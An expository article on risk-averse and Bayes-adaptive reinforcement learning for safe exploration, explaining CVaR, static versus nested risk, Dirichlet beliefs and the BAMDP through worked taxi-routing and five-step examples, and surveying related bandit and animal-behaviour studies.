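# Risk-averse and Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning for safe exploration

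## Reinforcement learning, risk measures and beliefs about the environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to behave by acting and collecting numerical rewards. The agent isn't told which actions are correct, so it has to try things out, and outside a simulator some of those trials can destroy equipment or hurt people. Risk-averse reinforcement learning changes the quantity the agent maximises so that bad outcomes count for more than in an average. Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning starts from a probability distribution over the environments the agent might be in. The agent plans with that distribution and takes into account that each new observation will change it. Both approaches are relevant to safe exploration, which means learning about an environment while limiting the harm that the learning causes.

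The average outcome is a good objective for many applications. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), Rigter gives the examples of manufacturing and online advertising, which involve little uncertainty or no prospect of catastrophe. His counterexample is an aggressive medical treatment that may have the best result for most patients but seriously harm a minority. Many people would accept a slightly worse typical result to avoid that harm.

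### The taxi as a decision problem

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, use the more everyday example of an automated taxi service whose navigation system is meant to keep journeys short. The direct route through the city centre has the shortest expected duration, but busy roads, red lights and pedestrian crossings occasionally combine to make it extremely slow, which leaves customers unhappy.

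The standard model for a task like this is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, a transition function and a reward function. For the taxi, the state is the junction where it stands and the action is the road it takes next. The transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to the new state s′, which also records how long the stretch of road took. Suppose the taxi receives a reward of 60 on arrival and loses 1 for every minute of driving. The return is a random quantity equal to the total reward from one run, here 60 minus the journey time in minutes. A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's next action based on what it has seen. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next.

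If the transition function is available, finding the policy with the highest expected return is a planning problem. Dynamic programming solves it by working backwards from the destination, using the values of later junctions to compute the values of earlier ones. The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the average value of the possible next states, under the action that makes this sum largest. In reinforcement learning, the transition function is unavailable and the agent has to learn from experience.

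Two kinds of uncertainty make the taxi's return random. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the environment. At the start of each day the system has no information about which roads are busy, and this uncertainty shrinks as the taxi drives and collects data. Traffic lights and pedestrian crossings add aleatoric uncertainty, which is chance within the environment. Even a taxi with perfect statistics about a traffic light will sometimes meet it at red. Either kind of uncertainty, or both together, can cause a disastrous journey, so Rigter and colleagues want a navigation system that accounts for both.

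### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Rigter advises against leaving the objective unchanged and adding a large penalty for late arrivals to the reward. Reward functions are already difficult to design, and a poorly chosen penalty can lead to irrational behaviour. Adding a penalty also makes it hard to work out what the system is optimising. The alternative is a risk measure, a function that turns the whole distribution of returns into a single number, which the policy is chosen to maximise.

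Suppose that the taxi can take the direct route or a ring road, and that four traffic situations can arise, with these returns:

| Traffic | Probability | Direct route | Ring road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.5 | 40 | 30 |
| Ordinary | 0.3 | 30 | 25 |
| Heavy | 0.1 | 10 | 20 |
| Jam | 0.1 | −20 | 15 |
| Expected return | | 28 | 26 |

The quantile at level α, or value at risk (VaR), is the return that separates the worst fraction α of outcomes from the rest. Formally, it is the smallest number z for which the probability of a return of z or less is at least α. At α = 0.2, the VaR is 10 on the direct route and 20 on the ring road.

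Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. On the direct route the worst fifth consists of heavy traffic and jams in equal parts, so the CVaR at level 0.2 is (−20 + 10)/2 = −5. On the ring road it is 17.5. If α cuts through a row of the table, only as much of that row enters the average as the fraction requires. The general formula, which takes care of such cases, averages the quantiles at all levels up to α:

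CVaR(α) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR(γ) dγ

A smaller α makes the agent more cautious, and α = 1 gives the plain average, under which the direct route is better (28 against 26). In this example, both routes have a CVaR of 25 at α = 0.8, and the agent takes the ring road for any smaller α. This lowers its expected return by 2 points but raises its return in a jam from −20 to 15.

The quantile, or VaR, is simpler than CVaR, but it ignores how bad the worst outcomes are. If the jam on the direct route lasts three hours, the return in that row falls from −20 to −120. The quantile at level 0.2 stays at 10, while the CVaR drops from −5 to −55. The quantile can also make pooled risks look greater than the sum of the separate risks. Suppose two taxis on separate routes each have an independent 15% chance of a return of −20 and otherwise a return of 40. The quantile at level 0.2 is 40 for each taxi alone, because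 the bad outcome has a probability below 0.2. But the chance that at least one taxi has a bad outcome is nearly 28%, so the quantile of their joint return is only 20, far below the 80 obtained by adding the separate quantiles.

A coherent risk measure rules that out. Rigter lists four axioms for coherence, stated for costs:

- an option that costs less in every scenario must not count as riskier;
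- a guaranteed saving must reduce the risk by exactly the amount of the saving;
- scaling all costs must scale the risk in proportion;
- the risk of two strategies together must not exceed the sum of their separate risks.

CVaR satisfies all four properties, but VaR fails the last. Another popular criterion, the mean cost plus a penalty for variance, fails the first because a change that lowers the cost in every scenario can increase the variance enough to make the score worse.

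### CVaR as protection against wrong probabilities

There is an equivalent definition of CVaR, its dual form, on which much of the theory of risk-averse planning rests. Imagine an adversary who may change the probabilities of the outcomes before the taxi sets out. The adversary may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α, and the new probabilities must still sum to 1. The CVaR at level α is the expected return after the adversary has done as much damage as these rules allow:

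CVaR(α) = min over ξ of E[ξZ], subject to 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1

Here Z is the return and ξ is the factor applied to each outcome's probability. On the direct route with α = 0.2, the largest permitted factor is 5. The adversary raises the probabilities of a jam and of heavy traffic from 0.1 to 0.5 each, which leaves none for ordinary traffic. The expected return is then 0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × 10 = −5, which equals the tail average. With α = 0.5 the largest permitted factor is 2, so jams and heavy traffic each get 0.2 and ordinary traffic gets the remaining 0.6. The expected return is then 16, which equals the average over the worst half.

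In the dual form, α also determines how much error in the model's probabilities a policy can tolerate. If a policy has a good CVaR at level 0.2, its expected return stays good even when the true probabilities of bad outcomes are up to five times those in the model. However, the adversary can only multiply the model's probabilities, so an outcome with probability zero keeps probability zero at every α. Lowering α therefore cannot protect against a hazard that the model leaves out.

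Robust optimisation is a related approach that does not assign probabilities to models. It usually takes a set of plausible MDPs and looks for the policy with the best expected return in the worst of them. Rigter notes that this can be very conservative, since it may sacrifice performance in nearly all cases to improve it in one that hardly ever occurs. This form also averages over chance within each MDP, so it does not address aleatoric risk. CVaR ranges from the mean at α = 1 towards the worst outcome with positive probability as α goes to zero.

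### Risk over several steps

There are two natural ways to apply a risk measure to a sequence of decisions. Static risk applies the measure once, to the whole return. Nested risk, which many papers call dynamic risk, applies it at every step, working backwards from the end.

Two fair coin flips show the difference between static and nested CVaR. Each flip pays +1 or −1, and the level is α = 0.5. The sum is +2 with probability 1/4, 0 with probability 1/2 and −2 with probability 1/4. The worst half of the outcomes is the −2 and half of the zeros, so the static CVaR is −1. The nested calculation starts with the second flip, whose CVaR is −1 whatever the result of the first. Adding this to the first flip's payoff gives either 1 − 1 = 0 or −1 − 1 = −2, and the worst half of that is −2, so the nested CVaR equals the worst possible outcome even though α is only 0.5.

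The gap arises from how much the adversary can change the probabilities. Under static risk, it can multiply the probability of a complete sequence by at most 2, so the probability of two losses can rise from 1/4 to at most 1/2. Under nested risk, it can double the probability of a loss at each flip, which multiplies the probability of two losses by 4 and makes them certain. The gap widens quickly with the number of steps. For 100 flips, the static CVaR at level 0.5 is about −8, while the nested value is −100, an outcome with a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. Rigter describes this compounding as the main drawback of nested risk, which can be far more conservative than static risk and has a value that is harder to interpret.

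The usual reason for using a dynamic risk measure is time consistency. *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) gives the common definition, which is that if one outcome is less risky than another in every possible situation tomorrow, it should also count as less risky today. A static risk measure can violate this when the agent keeps reapplying it to the rest of the trajectory. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) describes a decision maker who ranks two options one way today and the opposite way in every state tomorrow.

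A driver's choice between two routes can produce such a reversal. Traffic is equally likely to be light or heavy, and the score is the number of minutes gained or lost against the timetable. Route A gains 1 minute in light traffic, and in heavy traffic it either loses 2 or gains 2, with equal probability. Route B gains 2 in light traffic and loses 1 in heavy traffic. Both average +0.5. Before the traffic report, the CVaR at level 0.5 is −0.5 for route A and −1 for route B, so route A looks safer. After a report of light traffic, the CVaRs are 1 for route A and 2 for route B, and after a report of heavy traffic they are −2 and −1. Route B now looks safer in both cases, so a driver who had picked route A would want to switch after either report. Nested CVaR avoids the reversal because it assigns −2 to route A and −1 to route B from the start.

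Under nested risk, backward dynamic programming still works, and the best policy depends only on the current state. Under static risk, the best policy may depend on the history, because how cautious the agent should be depends on how well the run has gone so far. *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2021) explains that the Bayesian risk MDP (BR-MDP), which applies a risk measure over the current posterior at every step, uses the nested form for this reason.

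Time consistency alone, however, is a fairly weak recommendation. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) starts from a policy that no other policy uniformly beats and constructs nested risk measures under which that policy is time consistent. If a suitable measure exists for so many different policies, the property is little help in choosing among them. I think the choice between static and nested risk depends more on whether the designer cares about the outcome of the whole run or needs a rule that stays stable from one step to the next.

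### Learning as a change of belief

In the Bayesian approach, the probabilities come from a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible transition functions. The prior is the belief before the agent has seen any data, and the posterior is the belief afterwards. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a transition function is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the observed history under that function.

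For MDPs with a finite number of states, the usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of probabilities. Suppose a stretch of road through the centre takes 5, 10 or 30 minutes, with unknown probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. A Dirichlet belief has positive parameters θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃, one for each duration, and its density is proportional to p₁^(θ₁−1) · p₂^(θ₂−1) · p₃^(θ₃−1). If the taxi then observes the three durations k₁, k₂ and k₃ times, Bayes' rule multiplies this density by p₁^k₁ · p₂^k₂ · p₃^k₃. The exponents add, so the posterior is also a Dirichlet distribution, with parameters θ₁ + k₁, θ₂ + k₂ and θ₃ + k₃. Learning therefore amounts to counting observations, as *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) sets out. The predicted probability of each duration is its updated parameter divided by the sum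 of all three.

The prior counts determine the agent's initial estimate and how much new data changes it. With prior counts of 4, 4 and 2, the probability of a slow crossing is 0.2 and the expected duration is 12 minutes. After five crossings, one taking 5 minutes, one 10 and three 30, the counts are 5, 5 and 5. The probability of a slow crossing rises to 1/3 and the expected duration to 15 minutes. Prior counts of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 give the same initial estimate a tenth of the weight. After the same five crossings, the probability of a slow crossing is 0.53 and the expected duration is 19.5 minutes. With larger prior counts, the agent reacts less to a few unlucky trips but also takes longer to learn that the road really is slow.

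### The Bayes-adaptive MDP

An agent could update its belief after every trip and still plan as if the belief were never going to change again. The Bayes-adaptive MDP (BAMDP) removes this shortsightedness by making the history, and therefore the belief, part of the state. In place of the junction s alone, the state is the pair (s, h), where h is everything that the agent has done and observed. The transition probabilities are averages over the posterior:

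T⁺((s, h), a, (s′, has′)) = ∫ T(s, a, s′) P(T | h) dT

The notation has′ stands for the old history with the latest action and resulting state appended. The rewards are unchanged. The transition function T⁺ of this larger MDP contains no unknowns, so the problem of learning in an unknown environment becomes one of planning in a known environment. In principle, any method for solving MDPs can be used.

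This changes the predictions considerably. With prior counts of 4, 4 and 2, the probability of one slow crossing is 0.2. A planner who treats that average as the truth would give two slow crossings in a row a probability of 0.04. In the BAMDP, the first slow crossing changes the counts, so the probability of a second rises to 3/11 and that of the pair is about 0.055. With the light prior of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the pair has a probability of 0.12, three times the naive figure. Under epistemic uncertainty, bad outcomes tend to cluster because one bad outcome is evidence that the road is bad. An average over many journeys hides much of this clustering, but anyone who wants to control the worst few per cent of returns must account for it.

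A Bayes-optimal policy is a policy with the highest expected return in the BAMDP. Duff (2002), in *Optimal learning*, described the same goal as behaviour that maximises expected total reward over the agent's entire interaction with its environment, relative to a distribution of environments it is likely to meet. Such a policy needs no separate rule for exploration. The agent tries an unfamiliar road if the value of what it may learn for later trips outweighs the likely delay. On the last trip of the day, information has no value because the agent has no later trips on which to use it.

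Methods without this foresight need much less computation. Thompson sampling, for example, draws one MDP from the posterior and acts as if it were true, for a whole run or a fixed number of steps, before drawing another. It explores because the draws differ. It cannot deliberately choose an action whose only benefit is information, as the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes about one such scheme.

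Planning ahead takes a lot of computation because the number of augmented states, Duff's "hyperstates", grows exponentially with the planning horizon. Ten crossings of the same road with three possible durations already have 59,049 possible histories. A Dirichlet belief does not depend on the order of the observations, so counts can replace the history, which leaves only 66 cases. But a city has many roads, and the number of possible counts multiplies with each one. Bayes-adaptive Monte Carlo planning (BAMCP), which Guez, Silver and Dayan introduced in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012), approximates the Bayes-optimal action by growing a search tree from many simulated runs, each in a single MDP drawn from the current belief.

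A Bayes-optimal policy is optimal only on average and relative to its prior. Guez and colleagues observe that its expected performance cannot exceed that of a policy made with full knowledge of the environment, and that it reaches this limit if, for example, the prior puts all its weight on the true model. Because it maximises the average return, a Bayes-optimal taxi will accept a small probability of disaster whenever the expected gain is large enough. Rigter and colleagues' planner therefore maximises the CVaR of the return in the BAMDP, where both kinds of uncertainty affect the return.

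### Two senses of safe exploration

Researchers use "safe exploration" for two different aims. One is to avoid hazards in the environment, such as a collision or a trap (a state from which the agent cannot recover). *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) lists safe exploration in this sense as a safety problem, with examples that include industrial control systems and robot helicopters that may crash into the ground. It notes that common exploration methods either act at random or treat unexplored actions optimistically, and make no attempt to avoid danger. A programmer can forbid a few foreseeable disasters by hand, for instance by making a helicopter climb when it gets too close to the ground, but this is hopeless for an agent that runs a power grid, where too many different things can go wrong.

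Amodei and colleagues listed risk-sensitive objectives as one route to a more general solution to safe exploration, along with expert demonstrations, practice in simulation, exploration within a region known to be safe, and oversight by a trusted policy or a human. They also argued that a little prior knowledge is often enough to recognise a danger. In their example, someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs to know very little about the animal to see that the book is safer. In the Bayesian approach, the prior would encode this knowledge.

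Technical measures cover only part of the problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) discusses two accidents with self-driving vehicles and the findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board. It concludes that both happened primarily because the people responsible had not engaged with the safety features, rather than because of a technical fault in those features. A better objective for the agent would not have changed how those people acted.

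The other aim is to avoid losses from acting on poor estimates, which can occur even without physical danger. A taxi's learning algorithm may estimate from three lucky crossings of the centre that the centre is fast, and send every passenger that way for the rest of the morning. Rigter notes that even small errors in a model can produce significant errors in the resulting policy. This kind of caution concerns epistemic uncertainty, and it should fade as the data accumulate.

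A method can achieve either of these two aims without the other. Suppose a mountain road saves ten minutes but carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash, and years of records have established this figure beyond doubt. An agent that is cautious only about its estimates then has no reason for caution, and counts the crash only through its effect on the expected return. An agent that applies CVaR to the whole return at a small α may still avoid the road. Conversely, in a city where the worst possible outcome is a short delay, a method that distrusts its early estimates may avoid losing a good deal of reward, but it prevents no accidents because none could occur.

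## A five-step example of when a cautious agent explores

An agent has five steps. At each step it can take a safe action, which gives a reward of 0, or an unknown action, which gives +10 if the environment is good and −10 if it is bad. The agent believes the environment is good with probability 0.9, and trying the unknown action once reveals whether the environment is good or bad. The agent can also use a probe, which gives a reward of −1, takes one step and reveals the same information.

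| Plan | Good environment (0.9) | Bad environment (0.1) | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try the unknown action, stop if it is bad | 50 | −10 | 44 |
| Probe first, then choose | 39 | −1 | 35 |
| Commit to the unknown action for all five steps | 50 | −50 | 40 |
| Stay safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Probing yields 39 in the good environment because the agent pays the fee and then earns 10 on each of only four remaining steps. Waiting before a try or a probe only wastes steps. The payments within each environment are fixed, so all the uncertainty is epistemic and disappears after one try or probe. Static and nested CVaR therefore agree in this example.

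### Which plan is best at each level of caution

If α is at least 0.1, the worst fraction α of outcomes includes the whole of the bad environment, and the remaining α − 0.1 comes from the good one. For trying, the CVaR is

[0.1 × (−10) + (α − 0.1) × 50]/α = (50α − 6)/α.

The same calculation gives (39α − 4)/α for probing and (50α − 10)/α for committing. Probing beats staying safe once α exceeds 4/39 (about 0.103), and trying beats probing once α exceeds 2/11 (about 0.182). Committing is never the best plan, because trying earns as much in the good environment and loses less in the bad one.

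| α | Try | Probe | Commit | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 35 | 40 | Try |
| 0.5 | 38 | 31 | 30 | Try |
| 0.2 | 20 | 19 | 0 | Try |
| 0.15 | 10 | 12.3 | −16.7 | Probe |
| 0.11 | −4.5 | 2.6 | −40.9 | Probe |
| 0.1 | −10 | −1 | −50 | Stay safe |

An agent with α = 0.15 accepts an expected return of 35 instead of 44 to reduce its loss in a bad environment from 10 to 1. Below α = 0.1, the worst outcomes all come from the bad environment, so the values stay the same as in the last row.

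These numbers also follow from the dual form of CVaR, in which the adversary can multiply the probability of the bad environment by 1/α. An agent with α = 0.2 therefore makes the same choices as a risk-neutral agent (one that maximises the plain average) that gives the bad environment a probability of 0.5. Trying is best while this inflated probability is below 0.55, and probing is best between 0.55 and 0.975.

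### How the prospect of learning changes the decision

Without the probe, an agent that plans as if it could not react to what it sees must either commit to the unknown action or stay safe, and it stays safe whenever α is below 0.2. A Bayes-adaptive agent accounts for the option to stop after one bad step, so it accepts the unknown action down to α = 0.12. This option saves 40 points in the bad environment, which CVaR weights by 0.1/α, so it is worth 4 points to a risk-neutral agent and 20 points at α = 0.2.

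More steps make trying more attractive, but only up to a point. With n steps, trying has a CVaR of 10n − (n + 1)/α, which is positive if α exceeds (n + 1)/(10n). This threshold falls from 0.2 for one step to 0.12 for five and 0.101 for a hundred, but never below 0.1, the probability of the bad environment.

*Why wait?* (2026) analyses a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options ("arms") with unknown payoffs. A safe arm pays a fixed amount between 0 and 1 per pull. A risky arm pays 1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad, and one pull reveals which. The agent is risk-neutral and multiplies rewards by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. The Gittins index of the risky arm is the safe payment at which the agent is indifferent between the two arms. If ψ is the prior probability that the risky arm is good, the index is ψ/(1 − γ + γψ). With ψ = 0.1 and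 γ = 0.9, it is about 0.53, so the agent will choose the risky arm, with an average payoff of 0.1, over a sure 0.5. The difference between the index and ψ is the value of information. As γ approaches 1, the index also approaches 1, so a sufficiently patient risk-neutral agent always explores, whereas an agent with α = 0.1 in the five-step example does not explore however patient it is.

### Caution and the value of information

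As an agent becomes more cautious, the amount it would pay for information can rise and then fall. Suppose an adviser offers to identify the environment before the first step, and that without advice the agent can only commit or stay safe. With advice, the possible returns are 50 and 0, and the CVaR is 50 − 5/α. Agents with α above 0.2 would otherwise have committed, so the advice is worth 5/α to them. Agents with α between 0.1 and 0.2 would otherwise have stayed safe, so it is worth 50 − 5/α to them. The value rises from 5 at α = 1 to a peak of 25 at α = 0.2, then falls to zero at α = 0.1. A sure payment lowers CVaR by exactly its own amount, so these values are also the highest fees the agent would pay.

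Abbas, Bakır and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of Risk Aversion on the Value of Information*, proved that a similar pattern holds for expected-utility maximisers deciding whether to accept an uncertain investment. If two people would both reject the investment without further information, the more risk-averse one values perfect information less. If both would accept it, the more risk-averse one values perfect information more. The second result need not hold for partial information, which only narrows down the outcome.

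The peak at α = 0.2 is where the agent is indifferent between committing and staying safe. *The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference* shows under quite general conditions that the value of information, in units of utility, is highest at such a point and drops as the preference for one option strengthens. More caution therefore raises the value of a test at first, by making a confident agent less sure about going ahead, but lowers it past the point of indifference, by strengthening the preference for staying safe. *Making Information More Valuable* (2022) concludes that in decision problems with finitely many actions, greater risk aversion does not, in general, make information more valuable and may reduce the amount an agent acquires.

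### When the first mistake is a trap

In the original example, the agent loses only 10 on a bad first try. Suppose instead that a bad first try leads into a trap, where the agent loses 80 and can do nothing more. Trying then returns 50 or −80, with a mean of 37, while probing still has a mean of 35. A risk-neutral agent therefore tries, accepting a one-in-ten chance of the trap for an average gain of 2 points. The CVaR of trying is now (50α − 13)/α, and probing is best for every α between about 0.103 and 0.818, so even a mildly cautious agent with α = 0.8 probes.

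If the trap's penalty is L, the boundary between trying and probing lies at α = (10 + L)/110. It reaches 1 when L is 100, and for larger penalties even a risk-neutral agent probes. The lower boundary stays at 0.103 because the trap does not affect the returns from probing. A larger penalty therefore widens the range of α in which the agent probes, but it does not make an extremely cautious agent more willing to probe. Without the probe, agents with α below 0.26 would avoid the unknown action. Caution favours testing over avoidance when the test's worst result is much milder than the action's.

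Agents are also less willing to try the unknown action directly when a probe is available. In the original example, the probe raises the lowest α at which an agent tries the action from 0.12 to 0.182. *Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem* (Pourbabaee, 2021) reports a related effect in a bandit with one familiar arm and one ambiguous arm, whose payoff distribution the decision maker does not trust. The decision maker explores the ambiguous arm only if their belief in it exceeds a threshold, which rises with their aversion to ambiguity. Adding a separate, unambiguous source of information about the arm raises the threshold further.

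### Can caution make an agent take more risks?

In the five-step example, making the agent more cautious can never move it from staying safe to exploring, because the CVaR of a plan cannot rise as α decreases, while the value of staying safe is always 0. The same is true whenever the safe option has a guaranteed return and the agent applies CVaR to the whole return.

Novák and Willems (2018), in *A Note on Optimal Experimentation under Risk Aversion*, nevertheless found a bandit in which the more risk-averse agent is more willing to pull the risky arm. The safe arm makes payments of size s at random times, on average one per unit of time. A good risky arm makes payments of size h at a rate λ, and a bad one never pays. The agent values each payment by a concave utility function u, under which doubling a payment less than doubles its value, and discounts the future at rate r. It pulls the risky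 arm if its belief that the arm is good exceeds the cutoff

p* = (r/λ)u(s) / [(r/λ + 1)(λu(h) − u(s)) + (r/λ)u(s)].

Greater risk aversion raises the cutoff if h is larger than s. It lowers the cutoff if h is smaller than s, provided that payments are frequent enough for a good risky arm to be worth having. With r = 1, λ = 10, s = 4 and h = 1, the cutoff is 0.057 for a risk-neutral agent and 0.022 for an agent whose utility is the square root of the payment. With r = 1, λ = 1, s = 1 and h = 4, the cutoffs are 0.143 and 0.333, respectively.

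Novák and Willems attribute the result to the information that the risky arm produces. When payments are frequent, the agent soon learns whether the arm is good, which removes the risk it would otherwise face later. Chancelier, De Lara and De Palma (2009) had concluded that more risk-averse agents always favour the safe arm. Novák and Willems show that they reached this conclusion because an assumption in their theorem excludes the case where h is smaller than s. Keller, Novák and Willems (2019) give the same explanation in the journal version, which has the same title.

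However, for given r and λ, risk aversion affects the cutoff in the formula only through the ratio λu(h)/u(s), which compares a good risky arm with the safe one. In the first numerical case, the square root raises this ratio from 2.5 to 5 because it favours frequent small payments over rare large ones. The more risk-averse agent explores more readily because it has more to gain from finding a good arm. Fast learning lowers the cutoff for both agents but does not determine whose is lower. The result depends on applying utility to each payment separately, so it gives little reason to expect an agent with a CVaR objective for the whole run to explore more as α falls.

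Most bandit research in machine learning defines risk aversion differently again. In *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits* (2013), the best arm is the one with the best balance of mean and variance. The paper reports that finding this arm is harder than finding the one with the highest mean, partly because exploration makes the learner's own rewards more variable. Standard bandit methods favour arms with uncertain payoffs, whereas classical utility theory treats uncertainty pessimistically. *Gittins' theorem under uncertainty* (2019) addresses this tension by extending the Gittins index to agents averse to uncertainty.

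### How extreme caution stops learning

At α = 0.1, the agent in the five-step example stays safe throughout, although the environment is good nine times out of ten and trying would earn 44 points on average. Lowering the probe's fee does not change this. With a fee of c, probing beats staying safe only if α exceeds 4/(40 − c), which approaches 0.1 as c goes to zero. Even with a tiny fee, probing has a slightly negative result in the bad environment, which is the only one the agent considers at this α. The safe action also produces no data, so the belief stays at 0.9 and the agent will make the same choice in every later run. For this reason, Song, Wang and Zhou (2026) warn in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* that a fixed conservative attitude can hinder the exploration an agent needs later.

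Risk-averse learning algorithms can get stuck in a similar way. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested an existing algorithm in a grid maze with two routes to a goal. The short route usually has a low cost, but a guard occasionally appears and makes the cost very high. The long route has a fixed, acceptable cost. The algorithm maximises reward while keeping the CVaR of the cost below a limit, so it should learn to take the long route. When the guard was sufficiently rare, it took neither route and never reached the goal. McCarthy and colleagues think it explored too little and so overestimated the long route's cost. Their method chooses actions during training using optimistic estimates of reward and cost, and the agent trained this way found the long route. The drawback is that an agent that assumes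 low costs in unfamiliar places will sometimes be wrong.

Refusing to explore can also be correct. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies bandits with unbounded losses in which the agent may abstain instead of acting. Many standard algorithms begin by pulling every arm once, but in this setting a single exploratory action taken without regard to risk can produce infinite expected regret (the reward lost compared with a benchmark policy). If every situation is very different from those the agent knows, it has no cautious way to explore, and the best strategy is to abstain every time. By contrast, the agent with α = 0.1 in the five-step example has a test that would lose little reward, and refuses it only because of its objective.

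Animals show comparable behaviour. *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* (Shen, Dayan and Langdon, 2025) models 26 mice that were free to investigate a new object in a familiar arena. In the model, a mouse can approach cautiously, keeping its tail behind it, or confidently. Much like the probe, a cautious approach yields less information but gives the mouse a better chance of escape if a predator notices it. The model combines a belief about the danger with nested CVaR and a bonus for exploring. All the mice began cautiously. Seventeen later switched to confident approaches, but nine never did during the experiment, although no predator was present.

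For the nine timid mice, the fitted model has a low α and a strong prior expectation of danger. Their visits were too short to change that expectation much before the incentive to explore ran down. Shen and colleagues call this self-censoring. Their model predicts even these mice would eventually approach with confidence, though it might take a very long time.

The data cannot establish that risk aversion caused the behaviour. Shen and colleagues fit it equally well with a risk-neutral objective by letting prior beliefs differ between mice, whereas varying α alone was not enough. The five-step example has the same ambiguity, because an agent with α = 0.2 and a belief of 0.1 in the bad environment chooses exactly like a risk-neutral agent with a belief of 0.5. Shen and colleagues suggest that a suitable series of environments might separate the two explanations, because risk aversion still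 affects behaviour after learning is complete, while a pessimistic prior's influence fades with enough data.

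## Optimising the worst outcomes under a belief over environments

In the five-step example, each environment pays fixed amounts, so a single test settles which one the agent is in. Most environments also involve luck. A taxi that meets a slow crossing cannot tell whether the road is bad today or the lights just happened to be red. Rigter and colleagues address this case by looking for the policy π that maximises the static CVaR of the return in the BAMDP:

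max over π of CVaR(α) of G(π)

G(π) is the return from a whole run under π.

Earlier methods generally dealt with either epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty, but not both. Some assumed a single known MDP and guarded against unlucky outcomes within it. Others assumed a distribution over MDPs but used the expected return in each, so the planner was cautious only about which MDP was the true one. Rigter and colleagues describe their method as the first in model-based Bayesian reinforcement learning to apply a risk measure to both kinds of uncertainty together.

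### How the adversary divides its budget

Their Proposition 1 extends the dual form of CVaR to a belief over environments. The adversary can now interfere in two places. It may multiply the prior probability of each environment T by a factor δ(T), and it may multiply the probability of each transition within that environment by a factor ξ. All probabilities must still sum to 1, and for every environment and every possible run of H steps the factors must satisfy

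δ(T) · ξ₁ · ξ₂ · … · ξ_H ≤ 1/α

The CVaR of a policy is the lowest expected return the adversary can cause under this condition. Because the factors multiply, the more the adversary raises the probability of bad environments, the less it can raise the probability of unlucky outcomes within them.

Suppose α = 0.1, so the product of the adversary's multipliers can be at most 10. The city is congested on 20% of days, and on a congested day the taxi has a 50% chance of getting stuck in a jam. Jams never happen on other days. The return is 40 on an ordinary day, 20 on a congested day without a jam, and −20 in a jam. The adversary can multiply the probability of a congested day by 5 and the probability of a jam on such a day by 2, which makes a jam certain.

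| What the adversary may change | Probability of a jam | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 32 |
| Only the luck within each kind of day | 0.2 | 28 |
| Only the kind of day | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | −20 |

The last value is the CVaR at level 0.1 because jams make up exactly the worst tenth of outcomes. A planner that guarded against only one kind of uncertainty would value the route at 28 or 0, which understates how bad that tenth is.

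The adversary chooses the split that gives the lowest expected return. If only 10% of days were congested, it would use the whole factor of 10 to make congestion certain and leave the probabilities of good and bad luck unchanged, for an expected return of 0. Splitting the factor as 5 times 2 would give the taxi an expected return of 10. The designer cannot control the split, because a single α governs both kinds of uncertainty. A designer who accepts the risk of red lights but wants strong protection against an unfamiliar city therefore cannot express that preference in this objective.

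The proof uses the fact that the probability of a complete run in the BAMDP equals the run's probability averaged over the prior. The BAMDP probability is a product of transition probabilities, each averaged over the posterior at that point, and the denominators from Bayes' rule cancel in the product. For two slow crossings of the road with prior counts of 4, 4 and 2, averaging the squared probability of a slow crossing over the prior gives the same 0.055 as updating the counts between crossings. The adversary's changes to the prior and to the transitions therefore multiply the probability of each complete run by a single factor, which lies between 0 and 1/α and averages 1, as the dual form of CVaR requires.

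### The game step by step

Proposition 1 is awkward to use directly for planning, because the adversary would need a separate set of factors for each of possibly infinitely many environments. Rigter and colleagues turn the problem into a game in which the agent and the adversary take turns. The state of the game is (s, h, y), where s and h are the state and history from the BAMDP and y keeps track of the adversary's remaining budget. At the start, y equals α. Each round has four steps:

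1. The agent chooses an action a and receives the reward R(s, a).
2. The adversary chooses a factor ξ(s′) for each possible next state s′. No factor may exceed 1/y, and the reweighted probabilities ξ(s′) · T⁺((s, h), a, (s′, has′)) must sum to 1.
3. Chance selects the next state according to the reweighted probabilities.
4. The history gains the action and the new state, and y changes to y · ξ(s′).

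The five-step example shows how y works. At α = 0.2, an agent that tries the unknown action faces an adversary who can multiply the probability of the bad environment by 5, from 0.1 to 0.5. The probability of the good environment then falls from 0.9 to 0.5, a factor of 5/9. If the environment is bad, y rises to 0.2 × 5 = 1 and the adversary can no longer change any probabilities. If it is good, y falls to about 0.11, so the adversary could multiply later probabilities by up to 9. The expected return in the game is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−10) = 20, which matches the CVaR of trying the action at this α.

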